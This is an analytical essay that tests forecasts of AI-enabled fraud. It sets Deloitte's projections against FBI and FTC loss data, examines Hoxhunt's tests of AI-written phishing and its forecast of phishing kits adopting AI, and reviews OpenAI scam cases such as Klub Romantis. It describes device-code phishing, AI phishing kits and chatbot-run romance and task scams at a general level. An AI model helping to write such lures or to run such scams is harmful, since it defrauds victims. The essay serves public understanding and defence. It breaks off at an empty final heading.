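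## Deloitte's $40 billion forecast and US crime statistics

The NCSC did not say how much fraud or hacking AI would add. Four months later, on 29 May 2024, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte predicted in an article about fraud against banks and their customers that generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or video) "could enable" yearly US fraud losses to rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027.

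Deloitte's forecast looks much easier to check than "almost certainly", because it includes a year and an amount and is based on crime figures that the FBI updates annually. But the word "enable" is ambiguous. The $40 billion could be the money criminals steal with AI's help, or all the money they steal once AI is available.

### Scores, growth rates and scenarios

Deloitte gave a "generative AI fraud risk" score to each of the 26 types of crime that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tracked, such as investment fraud, business email compromise (BEC) and ransomware. It then chose growth rates for the different types up to 2027, based on past trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists. It did this for three scenarios (conservative, base and aggressive) in which criminals adopt generative AI to different degrees.

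If Lᵢ is the loss from one type of crime in 2023 and gᵢ is its yearly growth rate, a forecast of this kind comes to

losses in 2027 = the sum, over all types, of Lᵢ × (1 + gᵢ)⁴

If investment fraud, which cost $4.57 billion in 2023, grew by 40% a year and ransomware, which cost $60 million, grew by 10% (both rates are invented), they would cost $17.6 billion and $87 million in 2027. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the rates chosen for the few largest types of crime. Deloitte's note on its method gives neither the scores nor the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how Deloitte converted scores into growth or which crimes it expected to account for the increase.

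The text of Deloitte's article gives only one total for 2027, $40 billion. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives a conservative figure closer to $22 billion. *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts* (Richardson, 2024), a short article on a cryptocurrency news site, gives a base figure of $30 billion. The $40 billion is therefore the aggressive case, which fits Deloitte's closing remark that AI fraud could cost "as much as" that. Anyone who saw only the $40 billion could easily have mistaken the top of the range for the expected result.

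All three scenarios assume that criminals adopt AI to some extent, so the forecast has no baseline without AI from which to calculate AI's total effect. The closest figure is the $18 billion difference between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, which is how much Deloitte thought faster adoption might add.

### What the $12.3 billion was

The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, which Deloitte cites, lists 26 crime types with losses totaling $12.35 billion. The FBI's overall total is slightly higher, at $12.5 billion, probably because some complaints do not appear under any of the listed types. Deloitte's starting figure is therefore almost certainly the sum of the listed losses, which cover nearly all the internet crime that people reported in 2023, whether or not it involved AI.

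Some of the losses came from crimes other than fraud, including ransomware, threats of violence ($14 million) and crimes against children ($2 million). The FBI classed $17.7 billion of the $20.9 billion lost in 2025 as "cyber-enabled fraud".

Press coverage misdescribed the starting figure. Richardson wrote that "fraud from generative AI" would rise to $30 billion from $12.3 billion in 2023. If that were right, AI would have been behind nearly all the losses from internet crime, including ransom payments and undelivered parcels, reported in the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

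That leaves two sensible ways to read the forecast. One is that losses from all reported internet crime will reach $40 billion, which can be checked directly against the FBI's totals. The other is that AI will cause the $27.7 billion increase, and testing that requires knowing what would have happened without AI.

### Halfway to 2027

Growing from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years requires a rate of about 34% a year, since (40 ÷ 12.3)^¼ ≈ 1.343. Deloitte stated 32%, which would lead to only $37.3 billion. Rounding could explain the difference only if Deloitte rounded a figure of about $37 billion up to $40 billion.

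Deloitte's article doesn't give figures for the years in between, but steady growth implies the paths below, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Conservative (16% a year) | Base (25%) | Aggressive (34%) | IC3 total | Sum of IC3's listed crime types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 2024 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| 2025 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
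| 2026 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 29.8 | | |
| 2027 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | | |

The IC3 total for 2024 matched the aggressive path. The 2025 total was $1.3 billion below that path but still above the base one. The last column is the fairer comparison because it measures what Deloitte started from. Its 2025 figure was nearer to the base case.

Assuming steady growth slightly overstates how high the total had to be by 2025 to match the aggressive case. If some crimes grow faster than others, they make up more of the total each year, and its growth speeds up. For example, if investment fraud grows by 50% a year and everything else by 21%, the total reaches about $40 billion in 2027 but is $21.7 billion in 2025, compared with $22.2 billion under steady growth. The actual figures were lower than both.

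Losses would have to grow by 38% in both 2026 and 2027 to rise from $20.9 billion in 2025 to $40 billion. They grew by 26% in 2025, and two more years at that rate would take them to about $33 billion. The base case requires growth of 20% a year, and the conservative case less than 3%. The FBI publishes its reports in April, so its total for 2027 should appear in the spring of 2028.

Deloitte's base case has been fairly accurate so far as a forecast of losses from all reported internet crime. Those losses could still reach $40 billion, but they would have to grow markedly faster.

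### The trend before ChatGPT

Reported losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 37% a year. Extending that growth rate to 2027, with no assumptions about generative AI, gives $44.6 billion, more than Deloitte's aggressive case.

Losses also grew faster before language models were widely available. They rose by about 43% a year from 2019 to 2022, a period that ended a month after ChatGPT came out, and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The later rise was bigger in dollars, at $10.6 billion compared with $6.8 billion, because it began from a higher level.

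Deloitte's base case for 2025 came within about $1 billion of the actual figure on the like-for-like count. Extending the old trend would have given $23.6 billion, which was much too high. Deloitte's specialists evidently expected, correctly, that fraud would grow more slowly than it had before.

Even if losses reach the forecast level, that would be little evidence of AI's effect. If growth of 25% or even 34% a year is below the earlier trend, in which AI played almost no part, then the older causes alone could have produced losses of roughly $30 billion or $40 billion in 2027. AI may still have contributed, since the earlier growth included the pandemic years and the later growth might have slowed more without AI.

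### Email fraud did not take off

Deloitte made one narrower prediction, which is a better test because it concerns a specific crime that AI should have affected. Deloitte said generative AI could make business email compromise worse, since a criminal could target many victims at once with the same effort or less. In the aggressive scenario, it estimated that AI email fraud losses "could total about US$11.5 billion by 2027".

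The figures below come from three of the FBI's annual reports, including the *2021 Internet Crime Report*. The phishing figures for 2019 to 2021 combine phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity), which the FBI counted separately in those years.

| Year | Investment fraud losses | BEC losses | Phishing and spoofing complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.22bn | $1.78bn | 140,491 |
| 2020 | $0.34bn | $1.87bn | 269,560 |
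| 2021 | $1.46bn | $2.40bn | 342,494 |
| 2022 | $3.31bn | $2.74bn | 321,136 |
| 2023 | $4.57bn | $2.95bn | 298,878 |
| 2024 | $6.57bn | $2.77bn | 193,407 |
| 2025 | $8.65bn | $3.05bn | 191,561 |

Losses from business email compromise rose 54% in the three years to 2022 and 11% in the next three. They would have to nearly double in both 2026 and 2027 to reach $11.5 billion.

Even if criminals had used AI in every BEC case in 2025, the victims who filed complaints would have lost about $3 billion to AI email fraud. Including all losses filed under phishing and spoofing would add only $216 million. The comparison therefore does not depend on anyone recognising a machine-written email.

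The $100 million increase in BEC losses since 2023 is also small enough to be chance. One complaint in 2023, from a construction project in New York, was for $50 million, and two cases of that size would account for the whole increase.

Deloitte very probably meant $11.5 billion as a yearly amount, because it compared the figure with the $2.7 billion lost in 2022 alone. If "could total" meant a running total for the four years from 2024 to 2027, the prediction would be on course to come true. Ordinary BEC cost $5.8 billion in the first two years and would reach $11.5 billion by the end of the fourth even with no growth, but a scenario that required no growth would not fit the label "aggressive".

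Better defences may have reduced BEC while AI increased it. More companies may now telephone a supplier before changing its bank details. In 2025 the FBI and its partner banks acted on frauds, some of them BEC, in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million of it. If so, AI helped BEC gangs more than the totals suggest. That wouldn't make Deloitte's forecast more accurate, because it was for the losses that remained after any defences.

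### Investment fraud did

Investment fraud accounts for about half of the increase in losses between 2023 and 2025. Deloitte's text doesn't discuss it, even though it was already the costliest crime in the report Deloitte was using. The text discusses business email fraud and deepfakes, which are fake video or audio of real people. Deloitte must have given investment fraud a risk score and a growth rate, as it did the other types, and both may have been high. The text's leading example is a company employee in Hong Kong who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

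AI is a more plausible explanation for the growth in investment fraud than for BEC losses, because many investment scams depend on long conversations with victims, which language models can conduct. But the growth began too early for AI to have started it. Losses from investment fraud grew by a factor of 15 between 2019 and 2022, and by 2.6 between 2022 and 2025.

Cryptocurrency is a more obvious cause of the early rise. In 2021, when investment losses more than quadrupled, reported losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency rose nearly sevenfold, to $1.6 billion. The FBI was already describing romance scams that led victims into fake cryptocurrency investments, and it received 4,325 complaints about them that year, with losses of $429 million. In 2025, cryptocurrency investment scams cost victims $7.2 billion. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of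 these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. AI may make those workers more productive, but the gangs' business was already growing before they had language models.

### Why the phishing complaints fell

Phishing complaints to the FBI have fallen 44% since 2021, but the fall is probably an artifact of how the complaints reached the bureau. It therefore may not contradict forecasts of an AI phishing boom.

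People in the United Kingdom filed 303,949 complaints of all kinds in 2021 and 288,355 in 2023, but only 4,106 in 2025. No other foreign country came close to the earlier numbers. Canada, the next highest in 2023, had 6,601. Someone in Britain seems to have been passing on reports in bulk and then stopped. Those reports were probably mostly about phishing, since no other crime type had that many complaints.

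In the extreme case, if every British complaint in 2023 was about phishing, the rest of the world sent only about 10,500 phishing complaints that year, and the 191,561 of 2025 would be a huge increase. The age data also suggests an increase. Phishing complaints from people who gave their age as 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while the total fell. The arrival of the British reports may also explain part of the earlier rise.

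So this series can't show whether phishing grew or shrank. Even with steady reporting, it could undercount phishing, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a phishing email leads to a fraudulent bank transfer, the complaint may count as BEC instead. Counts of phishing websites, such as APWG's, avoid both problems but have other gaps.

### The FBI's first count of AI

The FBI labelled 2025 complaints that mentioned artificial intelligence, but had not done so for 2023 or 2024. It found 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. These figures cannot show a trend because there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

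| Crime type | AI-referenced complaints | Their losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632m | 7.3% |
| BEC | 135 | $30m | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 574 | $19m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19m | 2.0% |

Investment fraud made up 71% of the losses. The AI-referenced losses from business email compromise, the crime Deloitte singled out, were not much more than the Hong Kong company lost in one case. Some complaints were about other crimes, including 1,764 about extortion and 763 about harassment or stalking.

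If AI had caused all of the growth in losses since 2023, as the more ambitious reading of Deloitte's forecast requires, it would have accounted for about $7.9 billion in 2025. The losses labelled as AI-related were a ninth of that. Whether this counts against the forecast depends on how accurate the label is, and it can overstate or understate the losses AI caused.

Victims seldom know whether a person or a language model wrote the messages they received, and many don't know they are being scammed. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people who appear to be caught in cryptocurrency investment scams. Of the 3,780 people it notified in 2025, 78% were unaware of the scam, and so were unlikely to suspect that they were talking to a chatbot.

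The label also includes cases in which AI was only the product being sold, or in which the victim was guessing that a machine wrote the messages. Even where the criminals did use AI, the victim might have paid anyway.

The FBI reports that investment scams cost more than $8 billion, of which complaints with an AI connection made up $632 million. It says this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That doesn't follow, because the gap would be the same if victims had noticed every use of AI and criminals had used none in the remaining cases. The FBI's conclusion may well be true, but it needs evidence about the cases that were not linked to AI.

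SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article about the count, makes a similar unsupported claim when it calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure would be a minimum only if criminals had used AI in all the labelled cases.

A simple formula shows how much turns on the two errors. Let p be the share of the labelled losses in which criminals really used AI, and d the share of all losses involving AI that victims label as such. Then

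losses involving AI = $893 million × p ÷ d

If half of the labelled losses came from scams that really used AI, and victims notice one such case in ten by value, then p = 0.5 and d = 0.1. Scams using AI would then cost about $4.5 billion, or 21% of all reported losses. If the share is only a fifth, because most of the complaints are about fake AI investments, and victims notice half of the real cases by value, the cost falls to $357 million, or less than 2%. Nobody has measured p or d, so the FBI's figure is compatible with both estimates.

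If AI was involved in losses as large as the entire $7.9 billion increase, victims mentioned it in no more than about 11% of those cases by value, even if every labelled complaint was genuine. That low rate is believable for AI-written text, which leaves few traces. But an estimate of the losses AI caused would also have to exclude the money criminals would have taken without it, which could be most of the total for a scam that was already thriving in 2021.

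The FBI could improve its complaint form slightly by asking victims what made them think AI was involved, and by recording separately whether AI was what was being sold or a tool the criminal seemed to be using. The answers would give a rough value for p. Finding d would require investigating a sample of ordinary complaints, using seized computers or chat records.

### Losses nobody reports

IC3's totals also leave out victims who do not file a complaint. Their number is rarely known, because there is usually no full list of victims. The FBI got one for the ransomware gang Hive by infiltrating its computer systems, and found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

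If the same share applied to all internet crime, true losses in 2023 would have been about $62 billion, already above Deloitte's $40 billion before the forecast period began. But Hive's victims are a poor guide to other victims, because a hospital that wants to keep an attack quiet has different reasons for not reporting it than a widower who is ashamed of having trusted a stranger. People with large losses may also be more likely to report, so the 20% of victims who report may account for far more than 20% of the money lost.

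Deloitte said in a later article that losses are under-reported and that some victims who do report leave out the amount, often from embarrassment. Losses can also be overcounted. The FBI recorded $1.4 billion in losses in 2025 from cryptocurrency recovery scams, in which criminals offer to get back money the victim has already lost, but warns that some of these figures may include the original loss.

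A constant reporting rate doesn't distort a forecast of growth. If one dollar in five is reported every year, reported losses grow exactly as fast as real ones. But when the rate changes, reported losses can grow even if real losses don't. IC3's total rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025. It would have risen just as much if real losses had stayed at $62.5 billion and the reported share had gone from 20% to about 33%.

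A change that large in two years seems unlikely, but some change is plausible. Excluding the British complaints, IC3 received about 70% more complaints in 2025 than in 2023. More crime or greater awareness of IC3 could explain the rise. The FBI says that law enforcement often directs victims to IC3's website.

Figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, make it less likely that increased reporting explains the whole rise in recorded losses. According to Fortune (2026), the FTC found in 2025 that consumers had lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud, an increase of 25%, while the number of reports held steady. More of the people reporting had lost money, or they had lost larger sums, or both. The 25% increase happens to match the growth rate in Deloitte's base case.

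The FTC's $12.5 billion is easily confused with IC3's total for 2023, which is the same number but covers a different year and a different set of crimes. The two agencies' totals can't be added together, because a victim can report to both. Their figures for similar crimes roughly agree. The FTC put 2024 losses to investment scams at $5.7 billion, according to a CNBC headline that Deloitte cites, and IC3 put them at $6.6 billion. Both agencies' totals combine fraud that used AI with fraud that didn't.

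### Deloitte's second forecast

Deloitte's later article uses the FTC's data and forecasts only authorised push payment fraud, where a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. From the 48 categories the FTC tracks, Deloitte picked the 20 most open to this kind of fraud and estimated that they cost Americans $8.3 billion in 2024. It predicted $14.9 billion by 2028 in its baseline scenario and $18.2 billion in its aggressive one.

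Those figures imply growth of about 16% and 22% a year. Both rates are lower than the 25% in the 2024 base case, but the two forecasts cover different crimes, so the difference does not strictly show that Deloitte had changed its mind. Deloitte did change its emphasis in the second article, where it predicts that investment scams will account for most of the growth. The FBI's figures had also been rising in that category since 2020.

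The second forecast also comes a little closer to separating out AI's effect. Its aggressive scenario, in which AI-driven fraud outpaces the defences against it, adds $3.3 billion to the baseline for 2028. In the first forecast, the aggressive case for 2027 was $10 billion above the base case. But Deloitte expects generative AI to add to the growth in the baseline as well, so the second forecast still contains no estimate of what Americans would lose without generative AI.

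## Hoxhunt's forecast of mass adoption by phishing gangs

In April 2025 Hoxhunt, a company that trains office workers to spot phishing, announced that its AI now wrote more effective phishing emails than its experts did. It predicted that the criminal services that rent out phishing tools would soon adopt such AI en masse. Hoxhunt also collects the real phishing emails that its customers' employees report, so its later figures provide a partial test of the forecast.

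### The click contest

Hoxhunt sends employees a fake phishing email about every ten days and records who clicks. It has used this system to compare AI with its "red team", the specialists who write these emails.

In March 2023 the red team and ChatGPT each had one afternoon to write emails from the same brief. Hoxhunt sent four pairs of emails to 53,127 people in more than 100 countries. For the later rounds it built and kept refining an agent, a program that can carry out a multi-step task by itself. The agent received details such as the recipient's job and country, and sent 70,000 emails in each round. The results below come from Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025).

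| Round | Human click rate | AI click rate | AI relative to humans, according to Hoxhunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% | −31% |
| November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% | −10% |
| March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% | +24% |

Hoxhunt announced that AI's performance relative to humans had improved by 55%. The change was 55 percentage points, from −31% in 2023 to +24% in 2025. Over those two years, the click rate for AI emails fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.78%, while the rate for the human red team's emails nearly halved. If the red team's rate had stayed at 4.2%, AI would have been 34% behind in 2025, slightly more than in 2023.

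SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* missed this distinction and reported that AI had "improved spear phishing effectiveness by 55% since 2023". Hoxhunt's original announcement (Hoxhunt, 2023) had also contained an arithmetic error. It said that humans had outperformed AI "by 69%", but AI had drawn 69% as many clicks as the humans, which put the humans ahead by 45%.

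Comparing AI with humans within each round is reasonable, because employees may have grown warier of all phishing between rounds. But comparing those gaps across rounds makes sense only if the test stays the same. Hoxhunt's 55% figure depends on the 2023 round, even though the company says its switch from simple ChatGPT prompts to an agent means the 2023 rates are not an "apples to apples" reference point for 2025.

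The analyst firm Osterman Research liked the project but, in *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing*, drew attention to the absolute rates that Hoxhunt had played down. The firm read the human row as a sign that people had become almost twice as good at spotting human-written phishing. It also pointed out that everyone in the test had received Hoxhunt's training, and would have liked to see the same test on people trained in other ways. Hoxhunt's trainees had spent years practising on fake phishing, much of it presumably written by the red team, so they may have learned to recognise the red team's style, in which case some of AI's lead in 2025 came from its style being less familiar to them.

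The two agent rounds make a better comparison, because Hoxhunt ran them four months apart with much the same method. The human red team's rate hardly changed, while the AI agent's rose by 0.68 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.16. In November the agent did better than the red team against novices but worse against people with more than six months of training. By March it did at least as well as the red team at every skill level, and overall it drew about five more clicks per thousand emails.

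The March result doesn't isolate the effect of having AI write the emails. The agent could tailor each email to its recipient, while the human emails seem to have been stock templates, since Hoxhunt says the agent replaced its "traditional attack libraries". The agent also improved phishing emails that people had written. Hoxhunt does not report these results separately, so some of the clicks credited to AI may be partly due to the red team's writing. When Czybik and colleagues had a human specialist tailor each email as well, the specialist easily beat their models.

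### A forecast with "soon" in it

Hoxhunt predicted from these results "mass adoption of AI Spear Phishing Agents" in phishing-as-a-service, the business of renting ready-made tools, such as email templates and fake login pages, to criminals who could not build their own. Hoxhunt wrote that after this shift, mass phishing would become as effective as targeted spear phishing was at the time.

Hoxhunt's forecast gave no date beyond "soon", no probability, and no threshold for "mass" adoption. Its chief executive, Mika Aalto, made a safer prediction in the company's 2025 trends report, according to Hoxhunt. He expected AI to power significantly more phishing "in the near future" and to make fake messages of all kinds cheaper and more convincing.

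Hoxhunt had an interest in the forecast, since its post ended by offering customers the same agent for their training. But it also published an estimate that AI had written only 0.7% to 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024. In spring 2025, its competitor KnowBe4 reported that 82.6% of phishing emails from September 2024 to February 2025 used AI, according to Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025).

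### From 4% to 56% in a month

For most of 2025, phishing gangs did not adopt AI on the scale Hoxhunt had predicted. According to Hoxhunt's annual *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), the AI share of reported phishing stayed below 5% every month through November, when it was 4%. It jumped to 56% in December and was 40% in January 2026.

The November sample was smaller than the other two, but the 4% is consistent with the earlier months, and a 52-point jump would be very unlikely to occur by chance even in samples of a hundred emails. It is harder to tell whether the analysts identified AI correctly.

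The analysts looked for traces of a language model in the email and on the web page it linked to. The most telling were comments in the HTML, the code that sets out an email's layout. Comments are notes that the mail program doesn't display, and these emails had tidy ones such as "Main Content" and "Click to Call". Language models tend to label their code this way, while a criminal in a hurry has little reason to. The analysts also looked for emojis beside the main instruction, buttons with rounded corners, polished formal language, and highlighted boxes with a thick left border in a darker shade of the text's colour.

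Any of these could also come from a human designer or a marketing template. Hao and colleagues measured their detector's false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT, but Baker and Cartier give no error rate and describe the emails only as "possibly executed via generative AI". The method can also miss many AI-generated emails, because a criminal can delete the comments in seconds, and a plain-text request from a fake boss has no layout to inspect. The 56% could therefore be too high or too low.

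The data in Hoxhunt's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers only emails that got past a spam filter and that an employee then reported. The AI share can therefore jump even if criminals send no more AI emails than before. Suppose they send a million emails, 100,000 of them made with AI, and filters let through 9,000 of the other 900,000. If filters let through 400 of the AI emails, the AI share in inboxes is about 4%. If someone finds a layout that gets 11,000 of the AI emails through, the share rises to 55%.

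Hoxhunt's "14x surge" in AI-generated attacks is the ratio of the two shares. If the number of other phishing emails stayed the same, the number of AI emails rose about 30-fold and the total more than doubled. If the total stayed the same, AI emails rose 14-fold and replaced some of the others. APWG counted 4% fewer phishing sites in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, which fits replacement better, although the number of sites is weak evidence of the number of emails.

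### One campaign or one kit?

A single campaign probably did not cause the jump, because one gang running one scam would not normally need so many different lures. Among the AI-assisted emails from November and December, 18.6% offered free items such as phones and car emergency kits, 13.1% claimed to be from banks or other financial companies, 8.3% carried fake invoices and 8.2% claimed to be from the human resources department.

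A single phishing kit, or a few, could explain it much better. Baker and Cartier found the same boxes, buttons and footers whichever organisation the emails impersonated, with only the colours and sometimes a logo changed. That is what would happen if many criminals used the same template generator. Barracuda found that 90% of high-volume phishing campaigns in 2025 used kits sold or rented as a service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Barracuda report finds phishing kits doubled in 2025* (2026). If the developer of a popular kit uses a language model once to redesign its templates, thousands of criminals may start sending AI-made emails without using AI themselves.

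One candidate appeared at about the right time. *InboxPrime AI* (2025), published by the email security company Abnormal AI, describes a kit that the company's researchers first saw in October 2025. A criminal picks a topic, tone and language from menus, and the kit writes a complete HTML email, varies the wording for each recipient, checks it for anything likely to trigger spam filters, and sends it through Gmail. In November the developer switched from renting out the kit to selling its source code for $1,000. About 1,300 people belonged to the network around it.

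The researchers noticed a lot of polished AI-made emails, looked for a tool behind them, and found the InboxPrime AI kit, as Abnormal's Piotr Wojtyla explained in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 2.7.26* (2026). But nobody has shown that the emails in Hoxhunt's sample came from that kit, and the only links are timing and a similar look.

Individual services can grow or shrink that fast. Microsoft found that phishing linked to Tycoon2FA, a large phishing service, fell 54% between December 2025 and January 2026 and then rose 44% in February. Tycoon2FA was already shrinking in December, so its growth cannot have caused Hoxhunt's jump. But if its customers mostly used older templates, its decline would have raised the share of AI-made emails. Hoxhunt could help settle this by publishing how many separate kits and campaigns its AI-made emails came from.

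### The rest of 2026

January's 40% is the latest monthly figure in Hoxhunt's 2026 report. Cartier's *AI Phishing Attacks* (2026), updated on 12 November 2026, still leads with the December peak, so it is unclear whether the share has risen, levelled off or fallen since January. TechIntelPro's *KnowBe4 Research Finds 86% of Phishing Attacks Are AI-Driven* (2026) reports that KnowBe4's figure had reached 86% by April 2026. That was almost no change for KnowBe4, over a period when Hoxhunt found a large one. Barracuda's figure for spam in April 2025, 51%, falls between the two companies' figures. The differences are probably due more to what each company counts as AI than to what criminals were doing.

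The best evidence for Hoxhunt's actual forecast comes from another security company, Huntress, which found a phishing service with built-in AI, called EvilTokens, in early 2026. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* describes a wave of attacks on 344 organisations in which no two phishing messages were identical.

EvilTokens specialises in device-code phishing, which abuses Microsoft's login method for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The criminal starts a login and gets a code. The victim enters that code on Microsoft's real page and passes the usual security checks, which gives the criminal's device access to the account. Huntress saw 1,380% more of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), Huntress considers this some of the first evidence that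 prominent criminal groups are using generative AI to industrialise phishing.

Microsoft also reported AI-personalised messages and much higher success rates than in earlier device-code attacks, according to Cisco Talos' *Artoken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365*. This is close to what Hoxhunt forecast, though other improvements to the kit may explain some of the success. The evidence also covers only one service using one technique. Varied wording doesn't prove that an agent researched each victim, since InboxPrime AI can vary its emails by swapping phrases in a template.

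### Right about AI, early about agents

Hoxhunt got the direction right. Criminals started to use more AI in mass phishing, largely through ready-made tools, as it had expected.

Whether Hoxhunt got the timing right depends on what criminals were supposed to adopt. If any AI-made template counts, the shift took eight months, which is a fair meaning of "soon". But Hoxhunt had specified spear-phishing agents, and its own staff did not think those had arrived. Baker and Cartier write that the December emails were not "individualized spear phishing campaigns at scale". In March 2026 the company's technology chief, Pyry Åvist, said that agentic spear phishing "isn't yet the new normal", according to SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*. A prediction that by the end of January 2026 agents would write at least half of reported phishing emails, each for one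 researched target, would have been wrong, even though the AI share passed 50% in December.

There is also little sign that mass phishing has become as good as spear phishing. In many of the AI-made emails, the recipient's details were supposed to be filled in automatically but weren't, leaving placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" in the text. Hoxhunt also compared two fake Microsoft warnings about a full mailbox. The plain one from 2023 looked more like a real Microsoft message than the glossy, probably AI-made one from 2025, because real notifications tend to be plain.

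### Adoption and losses

Hoxhunt's series consists of emails that somebody recognised as phishing, so it provides little information about the ones that worked. It does not include counts of stolen passwords or money. Even if AI-made templates do collect more passwords, a gang that is short of money mules may not be able to use them to steal more money.

Some measures of fraud did rise after the December jump. APWG reports that business email compromise (BEC) attacks seeking a wire transfer increased 88% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the average amount requested rose 45% to $61,732. Companies may have paid few of the requested sums.

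## What AI companies' abuse reports show

Hoxhunt's analysts had to judge whether a criminal had used AI from details such as tidy HTML comments. The companies that run the models have better evidence, because they can read what their users type. OpenAI has published accounts of misuse since 2022, and Anthropic and Google now publish similar reports.

### Medical spam instead of propaganda

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 through its own service, so it could watch for misuse more closely than it had with GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and for people writing malware with Codex, its model for computer code. But it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. The paper gives spam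 for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies as examples of misuse that OpenAI had underestimated.

OpenAI had listed spam as a malicious use in February 2019 but misjudged how common it would be compared with propaganda. The mistake affected its safeguards. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study later found that such limits, which don't stop a three-line advertisement, had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

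OpenAI gave no figure beyond "hundreds", so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the misuse was spam. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. In the fraud cases it has published since 2025, it still doesn't say how many accounts it has banned for fraud in total.

### Scams enter the threat reports

OpenAI began its current series of threat reports in early 2024 but did not include a scam until a year later, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). A new criminal operation in Cambodia ran the scam, which was a form of romance baiting. It often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, replying to their social media posts about golf.

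| OpenAI publication | Fraud cases |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Romance-baiting scam from Cambodia |
| June 2025 | Task scam from Cambodia, one of ten cases of all kinds |
| October 2025 | Networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria |
| February 2026 | Fake dating agency and fake lawyers, two of seven cases |
| June 2026 | None |
| July 2026 | Mixed scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia |
| August 2026 | None |
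| October 2026 | None |

(In a task scam, victims pay money in to unlock earnings they have supposedly made from trivial online work.)

The three publications without fraud were about influence operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered Chinese accounts that had posted about data centres and tariffs. Some of the accounts were linked to a network spreading false claims about OpenAI. The August and October cases were Russian and Iranian, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Published cases first included fraud in February 2025, included none in June 2026 and included it again in July, but these dates don't show when scammers started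 or stopped using ChatGPT.

### Klub Romantis

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains the most detailed fraud case. A gang very likely based in Cambodia invented a dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, to defraud men in Indonesia.

The gang used ChatGPT to write advertisements and create a logo, then paid to show the ads to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose a type of woman and relationship from a menu, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, some messages came from workers using ChatGPT and others from software connected directly to OpenAI's models. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last, such as buying a VIP card or paying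 a hotel deposit. Finally, the gang demanded a large, invented fee, took as much money as it could and blocked him.

The gang also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and write daily reports estimating how much each target could still pay, which the gang called the "kill" value. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

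OpenAI knows little about the losses. It introduces the gang as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later says only that the gang may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. Its main evidence was what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. One of the few exact sums is in a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from a victim. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it was about $1,200.

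In the same report, OpenAI describes a second gang, also very likely in Cambodia, that offered to recover money people had already lost to scams. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to write material for at least six fake law firms and to create a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. One website linked to the gang imitated the FBI's IC3, and its "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account. A victim who used it would have reported the crime to the scammers and might never have been counted in the FBI's statistics. The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this either.

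### An investment club full of scammers

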